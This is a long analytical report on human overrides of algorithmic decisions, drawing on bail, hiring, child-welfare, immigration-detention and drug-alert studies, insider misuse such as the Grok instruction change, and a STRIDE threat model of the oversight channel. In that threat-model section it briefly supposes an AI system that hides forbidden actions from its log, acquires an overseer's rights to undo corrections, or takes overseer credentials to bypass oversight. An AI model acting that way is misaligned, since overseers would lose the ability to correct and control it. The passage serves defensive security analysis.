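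*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool estimated each defendant's likelihood of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 per cent of these recommendations. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants recommended for release and released 54 per cent of those recommended for detention.

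Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers could not just count the bad overrides. Instead, they relied on the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases showed roughly how often that whole group would miss court or face a new arrest. From this, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had followed the tool's ranking while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. They matched the release rate so that the comparison would reflect skill in choosing whom to release, not leniency.

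Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is wide. The other 10 per cent did better than the tool.

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. To find out what set the two groups apart, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information the tool had. The better judges outperformed their model, so the additional facts they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while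 the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release.

Good overrides were difficult for these judges because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing itself generally took less than five minutes. An overseer who interviews applicants for half an hour might do better. Still, the study shows that a right to override can lower accuracy even when the people who hold it are trained, experienced and legally obliged to consider only risk.

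Hiring managers could learn more about the people they were judging, but the results were similar. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The study counted an exception when a manager hired one applicant while a better-graded one went without a job. On average, the 445 managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made.

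Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations ended up with worse workers. They should have ended up with better ones if they mostly made exceptions because an interview had revealed something the test missed. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, workers stayed in the job for 6 to 7 per cent less time, which mattered to these firms because half their workers left within about three months. Data from the firms that also measured output showed no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive.

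The researchers could not see job offers, so in some apparent exceptions the green applicants may have turned the job down. They therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. These people stayed about 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red-graded applicants hired ahead of them. For greens passed over in favour of yellows, the difference was about 4 per cent and too uncertain to be strong evidence.

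The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence on the other side. Its staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool rates a child's risk of removal from the home at 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. The county later discovered that a glitch had corrupted some of the inputs, partly by returning zeros where the records held something else, so staff had been seeing wrong scores without knowing it.

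De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard what the caller said and could look at the county's records.

Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers treated the score the tool would have given without the glitch as correct. The result therefore shows that staff can compensate for a fault, but not that they can outperform a working tool. It is still a strong argument for keeping the power to override. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such faults are fairly common and that organisations seldom admit to them, so an office without human discretion could act on corrupted scores for months.

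### Goals that the system does not share

Some overrides look like mistakes only because the overseer and the system's designers want different things. In the early 2000s, Virginia courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The state hoped to divert low-risk offenders from jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it, and found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

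Age accounts for part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After judges began using the tool, young defendants' probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In the researchers' simulation, full compliance with the tool would have raised it by 15 points. Sparing these defendants was an error if the only measure is predicted reoffending, but a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less culpable than a 40-year-old would call it correct, because the score does not measure culpability. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives" and conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

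Discretion over goals can also widen racial gaps. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63 to 67 per cent. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of bail without a money condition by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, although the two groups had received it at similar rates before the change.

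Albright's data suggest that the statewide racial gap arose mostly because judges in places with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, for defendants of both races. The gap could have opened even if no judge overrode a recommendation because of race. Still, a Black defendant was less likely to benefit from the recommendation than a white defendant with the same score.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of hotline decisions in Allegheny County with those the tool would have produced alone. The disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation would have been 20 per cent under the tool alone, but was 9 per cent under the staff's decisions. Staff told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's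 limitations. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities at the same hotline, but they compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, so the two findings can both be true. A smaller disparity does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, and an office might reasonably accept some loss in one to improve the other.

### Blame and feedback

Overseers have their own interests to protect. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many judges said that releasing someone who then reoffends is worse for the judge than jailing someone who would have been harmless. A judge who thinks this way will override a recommendation to release more readily than a recommendation to jail, even if the judge has taken no bribe and assessed the risk correctly.

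Recommendations can reduce this pressure by letting judges share the blame for a bad outcome. Judges already had access to defendants' risk levels before June 2011, and the new law added a recommendation based on the same information. In a revised version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2025) uses this change to estimate that, in borderline cases, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. The most likely explanation, according to Albright, is that a bad outcome does less harm to a judge who was following official advice.

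Overseers may overrule correct advice when they are more likely to be blamed for one kind of error than another. Suppose auditors at a benefits office trace every wrongful payment to a named caseworker, while families who are wrongly refused seldom complain. When in doubt, caseworkers then have good reason to change the system's "pay" to "refuse", and little reason to risk the opposite change. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the office has encouraged the overrides that need the strongest justification.

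More public scrutiny does not necessarily help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the election.

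Feedback might improve their judgement more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a laboratory study by Dressel and Farid in which ordinary people predicted reoffending relatively well. Participants learned immediately after each prediction whether they had been right, and studies without that feedback found considerably poorer accuracy. A bail judge may learn that a released defendant was arrested again, but can't learn whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. This may be why years of experience did not predict skill among the judges Angelova and colleagues studied. The recruiters in the hiring study may also have had little feedback, since they were unlikely to supervise the people they had chosen.

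Even good records can mislead people about whether an override was a mistake. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail and the judge agreed, about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended, compared with 25.71 per cent when the judge jailed the offender instead. The overrides may have caused the additional crime, or the judges may have correctly recognised that the people they jailed were at higher risk, in which case the same figures would reflect good judgement. Stevenson and Doleac's finding that incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending for up to seven years makes the second explanation at least as plausible.

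### Poor recommendations and needless alerts

An override can look good or bad depending on the quality of the recommendation it replaces. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported early results from the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in which judges made only some decisions with the tool's advice. It suggested that the tool's recommendations might be harsher than necessary. Later analyses reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi support this, finding that judges deciding alone made fewer errors than the recommendations would have produced, and in particular imposed cash bail on fewer people who would not have reoffended.

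Judges who saw the tool's advice followed it 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. The trial covered 1,891 cases, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, requiring judges to follow this tool in every case would apparently have made decisions worse, while the same requirement would have improved decisions in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. Neither study can settle the general question of whether judges should have the power to override.

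Drug-safety software gives doctors much weaker recommendations than these. It displays an alert when a prescription might interact badly with another drug or trigger an allergy, and doctors dismiss most of the alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers accepted 40 per cent. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2 per cent of those overrides appropriate.

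With *q* at 0.68, these overrides pass the simple test of accuracy, but they may fail once harm is counted. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a potentially serious drug reaction. If dismissing a sound alert does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as obeying a needless one, the 158 inappropriate overrides did more harm than the 338 appropriate ones prevented. Most people would probably put the ratio higher, although obeying a needless alert can also hurt a patient by denying them a useful drug.

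"Appropriate" here means that an expert found the decision clinically justifiable, regardless of what happened to the patient. In a related study of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a researcher and a senior physician checked each override against written criteria and the patient's record, without knowing how often the prescriber overrode alerts. Their agreement score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

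Alerts can be so poor that the override rate is weak evidence of doctors' judgment. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted more than 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where inpatient orders produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs. Prescribers overrode 95 per cent of all alerts, and the records contained no reason for 37.7 per cent. Among the alerts that reviewers examined, prescribers most often wrongly dismissed those about allergies. A doctor who has to dismiss three warnings to order one drug probably won't read any of them carefully, even one about a dangerous allergy.

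This resembles the approval fatigue among Claude Code users, except that the easy response there was to approve and here it is to dismiss. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) notes that rising override rates have raised doubts about both patient safety and how hospitals use the software. Removing needless alerts would lower the override rate without changing anything about the doctors.

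### What an override rate can show

Suppose one caseworker at the benefits office reverses 40 per cent of the system's outputs while colleagues reverse 10 per cent. A manager might suspect corruption, though there are other possible explanations. The caseworker may handle a district where many people share a few surnames, so that the system keeps confusing their records. Or the caseworker may distrust the system after a bad week, or may think that wrongful refusals matter more than wrongful payments. None of these is abuse, and only the distrust after a bad week is clearly a fault.

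The override rate can sometimes reveal poor judgement. Hiring managers who made more exceptions, for example, recruited worse workers. A firmer test is whether the override rate is more than twice the system's error rate, because overriding that often must lower accuracy. For the system that is right 85 per cent of the time, the limit is 30 per cent, so a rate of 40 per cent exceeds it. The test works only if the decision has two possible answers, the office agrees with the system's definition of a right one, and the system errs no more often on the caseworker's files than on average. In the surname district, the system might be wrong in half of all cases, and a rate of 40 per cent would be well within the limit.

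Good and bad bail judges overrode the system equally often, so their override rates were no guide to skill. Telling them apart required data on outcomes and a fair comparison between judges, and any statistical monitoring of overseers would need the same. Dishonesty can be even harder to detect from override rates. A caseworker who follows the system in 999 cases but in one more clears a cousin it correctly flagged for fraud has an override rate of 0.1 per cent.

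## Misuse by people who are authorised to override

A caseworker who clears a cousin's fraud flag can do it from her own account, which is authorised to change the system's outputs. Security specialists call such a person an insider, meaning someone with legitimate access to a system who uses it against the purpose for which the organisation granted it. Protecting her password can keep out an outsider who would use it to do the same damage, but it doesn't prevent the caseworker from misusing her own access.

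Some insiders act from malice or self-interest, some take bribes, some give in to threats, and others carry out a superior's improper instruction. The log may look the same in every case, with a name, a time and a change from "investigate" to "pay".

Ditz and colleagues classify bribery and coercion as threats of "repudiation", a security term for prohibited acts that exploit a system's poor tracking of who did what. They warn that an overseer who can also alter the log can hide the act. A caseworker who can change both outputs and the record of those changes is therefore much more dangerous than one who can only change outputs.

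### Malice and the Germanwings crash

A malicious overseer needs only the access that the job provides. They can harm one applicant by changing an output, or all applicants by stopping the system. Ditz and colleagues mention the extreme case of someone who takes the job to undermine the system, and the milder case of an honest overseer who loses motivation under poor working conditions. Either can appear conscientious, since overseers are supposed to reject outputs they doubt. A caseworker who refuses a family out of spite can write "documents unconvincing" in the file, as a cautious colleague would.

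The 2015 Germanwings crash, which did not involve AI, shows how much harm one authorised person can do. On 24 March, the captain left the cockpit of an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

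After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code on a keypad if the pilots collapsed. Because a hijacker might force a crew member to reveal the code, a pilot inside could disable the keypad for several minutes with a switch. In 2016 the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, concluded that the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 had deliberately crashed the plane the year before, and that the door's security features had made it impossible to enter the cockpit in time.

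Lubitz overrode his colleague's means of getting back into the cockpit, not the autopilot, which did what he told it to do. The door's designers had to decide who would prevail if the people on either side disagreed, and they chose the person inside because they were thinking of hijackers. An office deciding whether to let one caseworker block another's stop command faces a similar choice, and either way, someone has power that a colleague cannot check.

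The flight data also contained a warning that was hard to recognise. On the outbound flight that morning, Lubitz had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while he was alone in the cockpit. The aircraft was already descending on instructions from air traffic control, so its path did not look unusual. Investigators understood the settings only after the crash.

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks, and Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. They argued that the practice did not make flying safer and could create new risks, partly because the cockpit door stayed open longer when people changed places.

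### The unauthorised changes to Grok

The clearest public example involving a modern AI system comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

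This was misuse of privileged access, not of a legally required override. Whoever made the change altered the instructions behind all of Grok's later replies on X, rather than rejecting a single reply or halting the system. No oversight law had created that access. Any company that maintains a chatbot has to let some staff change its instructions.

The motive is unknown. The published facts could fit political conviction, a prank or an instruction from someone senior. "Unauthorized" is xAI's own description, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

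People noticed the change quickly because the replies were so out of place. A change that made Grok only slightly more favourable to one side of a political dispute might have lasted for months. SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, change its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders look for subtle changes too, but it only helps if the published instructions are the ones in use.

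### Bribery and coercion

Bribing an overseer takes no technical skill, but the briber has to find one who can change the right output. In the benefits office, applicants whom the system has correctly flagged for fraud have an obvious reason to bribe the caseworker, who can clear the flag with an ordinary command.

A caseworker who takes bribes could also hide them by keeping her override rate normal. If she usually reverses ten outputs in a hundred, she can clear two flags for money and leave two doubtful recommendations in place that she would otherwise have reversed, so her total is still ten. Two honest applicants may lose their payments as a result, and the log would not show it.

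Some bribes would pay an official not to override the system. Suppose a fraud ring has learned to forge payslips that receive low fraud scores. It needs a caseworker who will approve the applications without opening them. The log would show her agreeing with the system, and if somebody later discovered the forgeries, she could plausibly blame automation bias. An investigator who looks only at overrides would miss these cases.

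Threats exploit the same access but can work even on an honest overseer. Better pay may make a caseworker less open to bribes, but it does not protect her from someone who threatens her children. A caseworker who suddenly starts clearing flags for a group of connected applicants might be acting under coercion, or she might have discovered that the system misreads payslips from a particular employer.

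Ditz and colleagues point out that attackers can also use bribery and coercion to obtain sensitive information. Overseers often need personal data to judge an output, so an attacker might bribe one for an applicant's file instead of an override. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no case of a bribed or threatened AI overseer. The threat is plausible because overseers hold valuable permissions, but its frequency is unknown.

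### Pressure from superiors

A superior may not need access to the AI system to misuse the override. The head of the benefits office can tell caseworkers to refuse more applications, and the log will record the caseworkers' names. In the model that Ditz and colleagues use, superiors also have higher privileges than overseers and can enter the oversight system, so a manager may be able to change decisions directly.

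Misuse ordered by a superior is especially hard to identify because giving instructions is part of a superior's job. The head of an office might tell caseworkers to look harder at applications from one district because there is evidence of organised fraud there, or because the head is hostile to the people who live there. In both cases, the override rate would rise across the office at once, as it would after any lawful change of policy, and no individual caseworker would stand out.

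### The US immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 to help decide whom to detain during deportation proceedings. Supervisors could override the tool's recommendations, and there was strong pressure on both the tool and the supervisors. Koulish and Evans (2021) analysed 454,891 of the resulting decisions from 2012 to 2016, along with later data, in *Punishing with Impunity*.

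The tool added up points for factors such as criminal charges, immigration history and family ties, then rated a person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. At first it could recommend release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond, or it could leave the decision to a supervisor. Supervisors made the final decision in every case. Officials had set the points by hand, and Koulish and Evans say that nobody had validated them against actual flight or danger. The tool was much simpler than modern AI, but supervisors had the kind of power over its recommendations that Article 14 requires.

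The Obama administration had presented the tool as a way to limit detention to people who posed a risk. The ICE officers' union opposed it because it threatened their discretion. Koulish and Evans found that ICE detained 73 per cent of people without bond in the period up to December 2013 and 92 per cent in the period that began in February 2015.

Part of this increase came from changes to the tool's scoring rules, which ICE altered 19 times between 2012 and 2016. According to Koulish and Evans, headquarters used supervisors' override rate as a main measure of how well the tool worked, which gave supervisors a way to influence its design. When they rejected recommendations for release or bond, the override rate rose and the tool appeared to be failing. If designers then made it recommend detention more often, supervisors agreed with it more and it appeared to have improved, even though it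 predicted flight or danger no better. Using data on 1.4 million detention cases, Koulish (2019) also found that officers' preferences explained changes to the tool.

The most dramatic change came in 2017, after Donald Trump took office. For people whom the tool rated a low danger to the public, supervisors' override rate rose from about 15 per cent in February to almost 40 per cent in May. In June, ICE removed release from the possible recommendations, and the override rate quickly dropped. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that before the change, officers had overridden recommendations to release well over half the time and recommendations to detain almost never. (This is higher than Koulish and Evans's figure presumably because theirs also includes people whom the tool recommended detaining as a flight risk.)

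Officers could still order release, as an ICE spokesman said in a 2018 Reuters report quoted in the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. But this power did little for detainees when the officers' superiors wanted detention. Hausman found that the change cut the share of people released, including on bond, from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent. Officers were only slightly more willing than before to reject a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they ordered release.

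Koulish and Evans argue that officers' overrides produced the new algorithm. The timing is consistent with that, but also with another explanation. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said it had removed the release recommendation to align the process with Trump's executive order on border security, according to Defense One (2018). Officers who rejected release that spring may have been following the new administration's policy before the agency changed the software to match. Hausman likewise treats the change as a management decision that the agency carried out through its software. The evidence that overrides shaped the tool is therefore stronger for the Obama years, when leaders wanted less detention than many officers did, than for 2017, when both wanted more.

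Whether these overrides were abusive depends on what the power was for. If supervisors were supposed to correct the tool's estimates of flight risk and danger, then detaining low-risk people to punish or deter migration was an abuse. Koulish and Evans conclude that this happened. An officer could reply that the government had lawfully changed its detention policy and that the tool did not yet reflect the change. A lawsuit reported by The Intercept (2020) challenged the policy itself, alleging that ICE had rigged the tool to detain virtually everyone its New York office brought in.

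The tool's poor quality makes individual overrides harder to judge. In February 2015, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) called it "not effective in determining which aliens to release or under what conditions". A supervisor who rejected its advice at that time might have been biased, or might have known that the advice was bad.

Later overrides drew criticism for releasing people whom the tool had recommended detaining. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 of 339,478 such people, about 3.5 per cent. The tool had rated 328 of those released a high risk to public safety, according to The Blaze's *ICE released over 11,000 'high flight risk' illegal aliens*. The department's inspector general also found that ICE had carried out no assessment for 33 per cent of the people it detained, as HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reported. The inspector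 general recommended a formal policy on how officers should document their reasons, especially when they depart from the tool's advice. Without a clear written reason, reviewers cannot tell from the records whether a release was well judged or careless.

Some of the most important decisions were never counted as overrides. In about 22 per cent of the cases from 2012 to 2016, the tool made no recommendation and left the decision to a supervisor. It did this for most people with a "special vulnerability", a category that included pregnant women, people with serious illnesses and victims of torture. Koulish and Evans's data include 21,674 people in this category who were not subject to the main mandatory detention statute. ICE detained 12,321 of them, or 57 per cent, although other rules may have required some of those detentions. A supervisor who wanted to detain such a person usually had no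 recommendation to override, so the decision would not appear even in a complete record of overrides.

### Break-glass access in Norwegian hospitals

Misuse can also be hard to detect when honest people use the same exceptions every day. Hospitals usually restrict which patient records each employee can open, but an unconscious patient may arrive on a ward where nobody has the right permissions. Many systems therefore provide break-glass access, which lets staff exceed their normal rights immediately and have the access reviewed later. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, defends the practice on the ground that having information available takes precedence over privacy in a crisis.

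Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital records system in Norway. Staff used exceptions to its access controls so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The researchers concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study, possibly the same one, in which staff had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records through exceptions and about 45 per cent of users had done so.

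The permissions were evidently too narrow, so people used the emergency route to do their jobs. Those figures therefore do not mean that nearly half the users were snooping. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons could help designers work out which access staff needed in normal work. But someone who opened a neighbour's record out of curiosity would have been hard to pick out among the thousands using the same route with the same preset reason.

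A later audit of four hospital trusts by Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, found that employees at two of them had lent each other their usernames and passwords. When employees share logins, a log entry shows which account was used but not necessarily who used it, so anyone accused of misuse can blame a colleague.

None of this concerned AI, and opening a record is different from changing a decision, but overriding an AI could become routine in the same way. If the benefits system confuses people who share a name so often that caseworkers must reverse hundreds of outputs a week, they will probably start choosing the first reason on the list. If the office fixed that problem, there would be fewer honest overrides, and dishonest ones would be easier to spot.

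### Whether a legal duty creates new insiders

Whether a law requiring overrides creates a new class of dangerous insiders depends on what people could do before the law applied.

Before the benefits office bought its system, caseworkers decided every claim themselves, and a corrupt one could already pay benefits to a cousin. If the law now requires that caseworkers be able to overrule the system, it preserves some of the power they had before. It may even make corruption easier to find, because investigators once had only the caseworker's decision to examine and now also have the fraud score that the caseworker disregarded. ICE officers were likewise making detention decisions before the tool existed.

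The inference is stronger where a process was fully automatic and no staff member could change an individual output. Suppose an online lender's software had always approved or refused loans without a human decision. To comply with Article 14, the lender might give twenty overseers accounts that can reverse a refusal. An applicant would then have twenty more people to try to bribe. The lender's engineers could probably have altered the software already, just as somebody altered Grok's instructions even though no law required that anyone be able to. But there may be only a few such engineers, and customers are less likely to know who they are.

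A stop button can give a caseworker more power than they had when caseworkers decided every case themselves. Back then, a caseworker working alone could refuse one family at a time, and halting every payment would have taken the cooperation of many colleagues. If each caseworker has a button that stops the whole system, one angry employee can halt all payments the day before they are due. Article 14 does not require the office to give every caseworker this button, so a badly designed response to the law could create more insider risk than compliance requires.

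We also have to weigh the new risk against the errors that overseers correct. In the earlier example, a weak overseer removed 125 of the system's 500 errors a year. If we count each corrupt decision as one error and ignore honest mistakes, the override power would do more harm than good only if caseworkers corrupted more than 125 decisions a year. That would be a lot of corruption for an office that makes 10,000 decisions. The calculation does not apply to the stop button, because a single use can affect every applicant.

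Abolishing overrides would not remove insiders either, because whoever controlled the system's settings would then decide every case. ICE's headquarters halved releases by changing its tool, even though officers still had the formal power to disagree. Such changes can be hard for the public to see. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first publication of the tool's method, eight years after ICE began using it. Ending caseworkers' power to override would leave fewer people worth bribing, but it would also take that power from the people best placed to notice and resist a corrupt change to the system.

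### What data exist

There appears to be no published count of abusive overrides of AI systems, so their rate cannot be compared with the rates of missed or mistaken overrides. ICE's data come closest, but they cover a simple points system and record what officers decided, not why. xAI described two incidents involving Grok as unauthorised, but there is no public account of the motive in the May case. Rostad and Edsberg could not feasibly check for misuse in the system they studied, so they give no rate either.

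The lack of known cases is weak evidence that abuse is rare. If an overseer is bribed to approve what the system already recommends, there is no override to investigate, and an organisation that catches a corrupt overseer may prefer to dismiss the person quietly. The AI Act's logging requirements have not yet produced any records, because its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. For now, the main evidence that authorised overseers will abuse their power is what insiders have done with other systems.

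## Attacks on the override channel by outsiders

An outsider with no hold over anyone at the benefits office could still clear a fraud flag by logging in as a caseworker, or lock caseworkers out of the system so that nobody can correct it. Ditz and colleagues look for such weaknesses with threat modelling, a security method for examining a computer system from an attacker's point of view. The analyst maps the system and decides what needs protecting, lists the threats, chooses countermeasures, and then checks for anything missed.

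### Modelling oversight as an IT application

Ditz and colleagues treat human oversight as an IT application in which the overseer is one of the processes. This simplification lets them examine a caseworker as they would software, by asking what information reaches her, who can send it and what she can change. They treat the AI system and the overseer's software as black boxes so that the model fits many workplaces. An office using the model would have to add the details of its own systems.

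The model has three entry points, which in the benefits office would be the application website, the caseworkers' login page and whatever access the head of the office has to the oversight software. It also has three exits through which an attacker might take information out: the decisions sent to applicants, the response to a caseworker's login attempt and the reports to management.

Ditz and colleagues draw privilege boundaries between parties with different rights, including the power to intervene. Users rank below the AI system, and the outside advisory board has no rights in the system. Four of the model's five boundaries separate the overseer from the users, the AI system, the superiors and the advisory board. An attacker therefore has several routes to the overseer that do not pass through the AI system.

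The last part of the map lists the assets that need protecting. Two are the overseers' login credentials and the personal data they use. Of the more abstract assets, three come from standard computer security: confidentiality, integrity (correct data and functions) and availability. The other four are Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. Including these conditions is probably the paper's most useful step, because an attack on the caseworker's judgement then counts as a security failure even if every computer in the office is working properly.

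### Six kinds of threat

Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE to find the threats. It is a standard checklist named after the initials of its six categories. The table applies each category to the benefits office.

| Threat | Example | What the attack damages |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (acting under a false identity) | An outsider steals a caseworker's login and clears fraud flags in her name | Her control over the acts recorded as hers |
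| Tampering (altering data or behaviour) | An outsider corrupts the system's training data, so that it accepts certain forged payslips | Her understanding of how the system behaves |
| Repudiation (prohibited acts that the system fails to track) | An outsider manipulates the AI system into a forbidden action and into hiding it in the log | The office's ability to find out what happened |
| Information disclosure (reading data without permission) | An outsider intercepts what the system sends to caseworkers | The secrecy of applicants' data and the office's checks |
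| Denial of service (making a system unavailable) | An outsider overloads the caseworkers' network while the AI system keeps running | Her power to intervene |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have) | An outsider manipulates the AI system into acquiring a caseworker's rights, and it undoes her corrections | Her power to intervene |

Ditz and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI agent could obtain its overseer's credentials and impersonate the overseer, which would bypass human oversight completely.

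Only some of these threats exist because of human oversight. Stealing an overseer's login, intercepting the messages sent to overseers and blocking their network are possible only where there are overseers. But an outsider can also corrupt the training data of a fully automatic system, and the damage may be worse if no caseworker is there to notice it. Oversight therefore adds less attack surface than the full list of threats might suggest.

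The harm also depends on whether an attacker blocks the override or takes control of it. Suppose caseworkers correct 125 of the system's errors a year, as in the earlier example. If an attacker locks them out for a month, the office loses about ten corrections but is otherwise no worse off than if it had no overseers. But an attacker with a stolen login can make changes that would be impossible without the override. A corrupt caseworker is limited by her working hours, whereas a program using her login might reverse hundreds of decisions in minutes if the office sets no limit.

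Silencing the overseer is more serious when an error does immediate harm. If a factory robot is about to injure someone, a one-minute lockout can matter more than a month-long lockout at a benefits office. A lockout can also be worse than having no overseer if the factory removed a safety barrier because it relied on the stop button.

### Countermeasures and the limits of the model

Ditz and colleagues recommend six kinds of protection, most of them familiar from computer security. These include intrusion detection software, which monitors the network for signs of a break-in, and encryption, which makes intercepted messages unreadable. Network management distinguishes a flood of malicious requests from normal traffic and filters it out. In red teaming, an independent group attacks the system with methods a real attacker might use, so that the organisation can repair the weaknesses the group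 finds.

The other two measures are transparency about the AI system and training for the people who oversee it. Transparency about training data, software components and how the system works can help an organisation notice tampering, including by a supplier. Training can teach overseers to recognise someone impersonating a manager to get a password, and to report bribes and threats through a secure channel. The training would include exercises such as simulated phishing, in which the organisation sends its own staff deceptive messages to see how they respond.

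Publishing how the benefits office decides which payslips to check would help auditors, but it would also help people forging payslips. The office could instead give auditors the details and publish only a summary.

The list is meant as a minimum, but none of its six headings covers stronger login checks or a log that overseers and the AI system cannot edit, even though Ditz and colleagues warn about stolen credentials and altered logs. An office that bought only what is on the list might detect an intruder on its network and still accept a caseworker's stolen password as proof of identity.

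The larger limitation is that the analysis is conceptual. Ditz and colleagues measured no attacks, tested no countermeasures and did not estimate which threats are likely. They recommend that organisations rate each threat by how easy it would be to exploit and how much damage it could do. Until somebody does that for real installations, readers can use the model to identify where an attacker might strike, but not to estimate how often attacks will succeed.

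Article 15 of the AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This duty seems to cover an override button that the provider builds into the system. It is less clear whether it also covers a deployer's own arrangements, such as shared passwords at the benefits office or a payment program that the office connected itself, and an attacker could target these instead if they were weaker.

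### Railway stop signals

Outsiders have already attacked older kinds of stop function. Poland's railways have an emergency function called radio-stop, which lets a driver or dispatcher who sees danger transmit a signal that makes the trains within range brake. In August 2023, someone without authority transmitted the signal near the north-western city of Szczecin and halted about 20 trains. Similar incidents occurred elsewhere in Poland that weekend, and police arrested two Polish men, one of them reportedly a police officer. The railway said that passengers had not been in danger, and traffic resumed within hours.

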